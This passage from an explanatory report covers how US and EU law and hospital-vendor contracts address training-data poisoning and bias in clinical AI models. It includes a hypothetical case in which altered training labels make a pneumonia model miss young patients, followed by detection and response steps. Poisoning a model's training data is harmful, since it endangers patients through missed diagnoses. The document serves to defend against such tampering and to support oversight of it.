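The HHS Office for Civil Rights planned to finish a separate set of changes to HIPAA's Privacy Rule in August 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. The original January 2021 proposal included an exception to the minimum-necessary rule for coordinating one person's care. Such an exception would not justify an AI developer collecting more data for training.

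### The delayed Security Rule

In January 2025 the Office for Civil Rights proposed a much stricter Security Rule. The law firm Alston & Bird called its requirements "prescriptive, strict" in *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025). Hospitals and vendors would have to encrypt patient information, use multifactor authentication and keep an inventory of their systems. They would also have to scan for weaknesses every six months and run a yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Each vendor would have to confirm its protections to the hospital in writing once a year.

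A penetration test might reveal that an outsider could reach the label file. It would not reveal that someone had already changed the labels.

The proposal is not yet law. The department had planned to finish it in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), takes the new date as a sign that the department still intends to issue a final rule. Such dates are estimates, and hospitals remain under the existing rule in the meantime, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out. A hospital that wants the stricter protections sooner has to put them in its contracts.

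### American rules for devices and decision tools

Device law binds the manufacturer, not the hospital. Since 2023, a company seeking FDA authorisation for a device that can connect to the internet has had to explain how it will find and fix security weaknesses after sale. It must also list the device's software components. That list covers code, so the manufacturer need not include the training data or the firm that labelled them.

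The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends security testing, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses data poisoning and recommends reporting results separately for different patient groups. The guidance describes what the agency expects, but manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way. Much clinical AI also falls outside device law, including most software that drafts notes or checks admissions against payment rules.

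A rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids providers and insurers that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about care. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A hospital that found its model was missing pneumonia in women would have to act whether the cause was ordinary bias or sabotage.

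The duty to identify such tools may not cover an X-ray model whose only input is an image, even though the model can infer a patient's sex from that image. The general ban on discrimination still applies. Insurance status is not a protected trait, so the rule does not directly cover a model that performs poorly for patients on Medicaid. The rule also does not specify which error rate to measure or how many patients to test.

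### Alteration counts as a breach in Europe

The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. X-rays labelled with a study number instead of a name are still personal data for anyone who can reasonably trace them to a patient, so the GDPR covers more of the data in a training set than HIPAA does.

The GDPR also counts unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach. A hospital that learns of a breach must tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the patients if the risk is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring hospitals to tell the regulator only about high-risk breaches. Neither version requires a hospital to compare its model's errors between patient groups.

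### The AI Act names poisoning, but not until 2028

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. A model that detects pneumonia on X-rays would normally qualify. Article 15 of the Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to make them resilient to attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. The defences must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

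"Where appropriate" leaves much to the vendor's judgement, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard such terms are to apply. Article 15 requires vendors to declare their system's accuracy but not to break it down by group. Other parts of the Act partly fill that gap by requiring vendors to examine their training data for bias and to include in their technical documentation the accuracy for the particular groups on whom they intend the system to be used.

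These requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, set their start date for devices at 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in a separate annex, including emergency patient triage. Until the requirements apply, vendors of AI devices must follow existing device law, which requires sound software and information security but does not mention poisoning.

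Many models will still be exempt from the new rules in August 2028. If a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include those sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also waive particular duties, including those in Article 15, where device law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

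A larger change could come from revising device law. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). National governments must also agree before the law changes.

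If medical devices moved to the part of the Act that now covers machinery, Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against an earlier attempt to move them, warning that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties attached to it. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband makes a similar objection to the current reform. It represents German testing companies, which stand to gain from more testing. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, objects to parallel requirements under two laws and sees the revision as the way to remove them.

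The outcome depends on the new device rules. When the European Union moved machinery, it also ordered the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A similar order for devices could preserve the protection against poisoning. Without one, the only binding rule that mentions poisoning by name would not apply to most medical models.

Article 4a of the amended Act already allows vendors and hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit an audit in which the hospital keeps the demographic table and the vendor sees only study numbers, but the article does not require anyone to check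 for bias.

### Is adversarial testing mandatory?

Abtahi and colleagues write that regulators and clinical validation "rarely" mandate tests of a model's resistance to attack, and the rules largely support this claim. HIPAA requires periodic security evaluations, the GDPR requires regular testing of security measures, and US device law requires reasonable assurance that a device is secure. A company could satisfy all three by testing its servers, passwords and software, without testing how training on false labels would affect its model.

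The clearest exception is the AI Act, which already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing addresses large-scale risks to society. It need not cover a vendor's medical fine-tuning or a hospital's retrieval store, even if the hospital uses a product built on one of these models.

From 2028, Article 15 may in practice require vendors to test their detectors on poisoned data, because they could hardly show that they can detect poisoning without doing so. Whether it does will depend largely on technical standards that are still missing.

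### What a contract can add

A contract can fill many of these gaps. The GDPR already gives European hospitals several terms that American hospitals have to negotiate.

| Subject | HIPAA | GDPR | What a contract can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on patient data | Only as the agreement or the law permits | Only on the hospital's instructions | A clear yes or no for each purpose, including for de-identified data |
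| Subcontractors | Must accept the same limits | Need the hospital's authorisation | A list of names and tasks, including labelling firms and cloud hosts |
| Changes to the model | Nothing | Nothing specific | Notice before each change, with results by group for the old and new versions |
| Audits | The government may inspect the vendor's practices | The hospital may audit and inspect | Access to label histories and change logs, and the right to test the model |
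| Breach notice | Within 60 days | "Without undue delay" | A deadline in hours, covering altered labels and weights |
| Deletion | Return or destroy data at the end, if feasible | Return or delete, as the hospital chooses | A deadline, a log for each copy and a rule for models already trained |
| Earlier versions | Nothing | Nothing specific | A working copy of the last accepted model |

The contract's wording on training matters because a vendor may read permission to "improve its services" as permission to train a product for other customers. If the agreement also lets the vendor de-identify the data, HIPAA will not restrict how the de-identified data is used, so the contract has to cover it explicitly.

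A contract clause on model changes should cover retraining, a different base model, a new threshold and new documents in the retrieval store, because each can alter the model's answers while the software keeps the same version number. The clause should also require a hash of each new model file. Vendors should deliver security fixes to the surrounding software separately from new weights, so that a hospital can return to an older model without losing those fixes.

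Audit rights are hard to use because a vendor with 600 customers cannot host 600 inspections, and may offer one independent auditor's report instead. The report is reasonable for server security, but the hospital still needs permission to test the model on its own patients and to share the results with regulators and other hospitals. Otherwise, a confidentiality clause could stop two hospitals from discovering that the same update had made the model fail for the same patient group.

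Short deadlines for reporting breaches would have helped in several of the cases described earlier. But a vendor can't report a breach it hasn't detected, and HIPAA lets law enforcement delay a notice.

A deletion clause needs an exception for investigations, and logs need to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Abtahi and colleagues think a poisoned model could go unnoticed for up to a year, in which case six months would be too short.

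The hospital's contract binds the vendor but not the vendor's suppliers. European Union law will require the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services, and the vendor can face a fine for not having one. The law exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the publisher of a free image network, like the one the pneumonia model in the opening example was built on, would not have to sign such an agreement.

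A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk model will take on the vendor's legal duties. The original vendor must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and give enough access for testing.

### One suspected poisoning, from alarm to patients

Suppose a hospital installs version 5 of its pneumonia model on 1 March. By the end of May, doctors have confirmed pneumonia in 40 patients under 20, including 18 whom the model had cleared. The contract let the hospital keep version 4, so staff run the same 40 X-rays through it. Version 4 misses eight, in line with its earlier record. Version 5 missed 11 patients whom version 4 caught, while version 4 missed one whom version 5 caught. If both versions were equally likely to miss these patients, a split at least this lopsided against version 5 would occur about three times in 1,000.

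The hospital can protect patients before it knows the cause. It returns to version 4 the same day and warns radiologists not to rely on recent clear results for young patients. If it had no trustworthy earlier version, it would switch the model off and have radiologists read the X-rays unaided.

Staff then save a copy of version 5, its scores and the installation records. They notify the vendor under the contract and ask it to suspend all deletion and preserve the training labels and access logs.

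The vendor first compares the hash of the hospital's model file with that of the file it released. If they differ, someone changed the model after its release, and investigators check the delivery system and the hospital's server. In this example the hashes match, so the fault arose before release. The change log shows that version 5 used new labels from a subcontractor. Radiologists re-read 100 young patients' X-rays that were labelled "no finding" and find pneumonia in 15. One account had changed all 15 labels in one night.

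This points to tampering, but a faulty program running under that account could have done the same, and someone could have stolen the account's password. The vendor suspends the account and warns every other hospital that installed version 5. It should not wait for proof of intent before warning them, because patients at those hospitals face the same risk either way.

In the United States, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days if the device may have contributed to a serious injury. If it may have contributed to a death, the hospital must also tell the FDA within that time. In the EU, if the altered labels belonged to the hospital's identifiable patients, the 72-hour deadline starts when the hospital becomes aware of the breach.

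The hospital then checks for patients the model may have missed. Between March and May, the model scored 400 X-rays from people under 20 and cleared 340. Doctors already know about 18 of those cases, which leaves 322 to check. The hospital runs them through version 4, which flags 30. A radiologist who has not seen either model's score reads those 30 first and then the rest. Doctors contact anyone whose pneumonia was missed. By then, most of these patients will have recovered or come back sicker, so the review may help few of them. It would matter far more for a model that looks for slow-growing tumours. Acting quickly also keeps the review manageable, since a year's delay would have meant sorting through about 1,600 X-rays instead of 400.

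The vendor has to correct the labels before it retrains the model, and leave out reports that radiologists wrote with version 5's help, because those reports may repeat that version's mistakes. Before accepting the new version, the hospital tests it on the hospital's own confirmed cases, checking each age group separately. If the investigation never establishes whether someone acted deliberately, the repair is the same, but the vendor should assume an attacker may still have access.

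### Can small hospitals use these terms?

Industry guidance on these attacks is still developing. The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that sets standards for health AI, announced a cybersecurity work group in August 2026 with nearly 100 leaders from health systems, insurers and industry. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that the group meets every two weeks and aims to publish a risk assessment tool and playbooks by the end of the year. This guidance will be voluntary. The coalition formed the group partly because of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so it focuses mainly on attackers who use powerful AI. Such an attacker might break into a label store and poison the training data, but checking whether a clinical model treats patient groups equally is a different problem.

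A small hospital may be unable to negotiate terms like these. Many hospitals get their predictive models from the company that runs their health records, and a small customer can't credibly threaten to replace its whole records system over an audit clause. It may also have no one who can read a label history. Small and rural providers objected to the proposed Security Rule on similar grounds, citing the cost of mandatory encryption and multifactor authentication. The American discrimination rule reduces the legal risk for small hospitals, though not the medical risk to their patients, by letting the regulator consider a provider's size and resources when judging whether its efforts were reasonable.

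The objection is stronger for audit rights, which need skilled staff, than for a short deadline for reporting breaches, a date for deleting data or a working copy of the previous model. A hospital can use those three with little effort once the vendor has agreed to them, so a buyer with little leverage could ask for them first. Several hospitals could also negotiate through a shared purchasing group.

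Even with a perfect contract, a small hospital will struggle to check a model's results by patient group. If it X-rays 200 children a year and 10% have pneumonia, it needs five years to collect 100 cases. Five such hospitals using the same version of the model could collect them in one year by sharing only how many children had pneumonia and how many of those cases the model missed.
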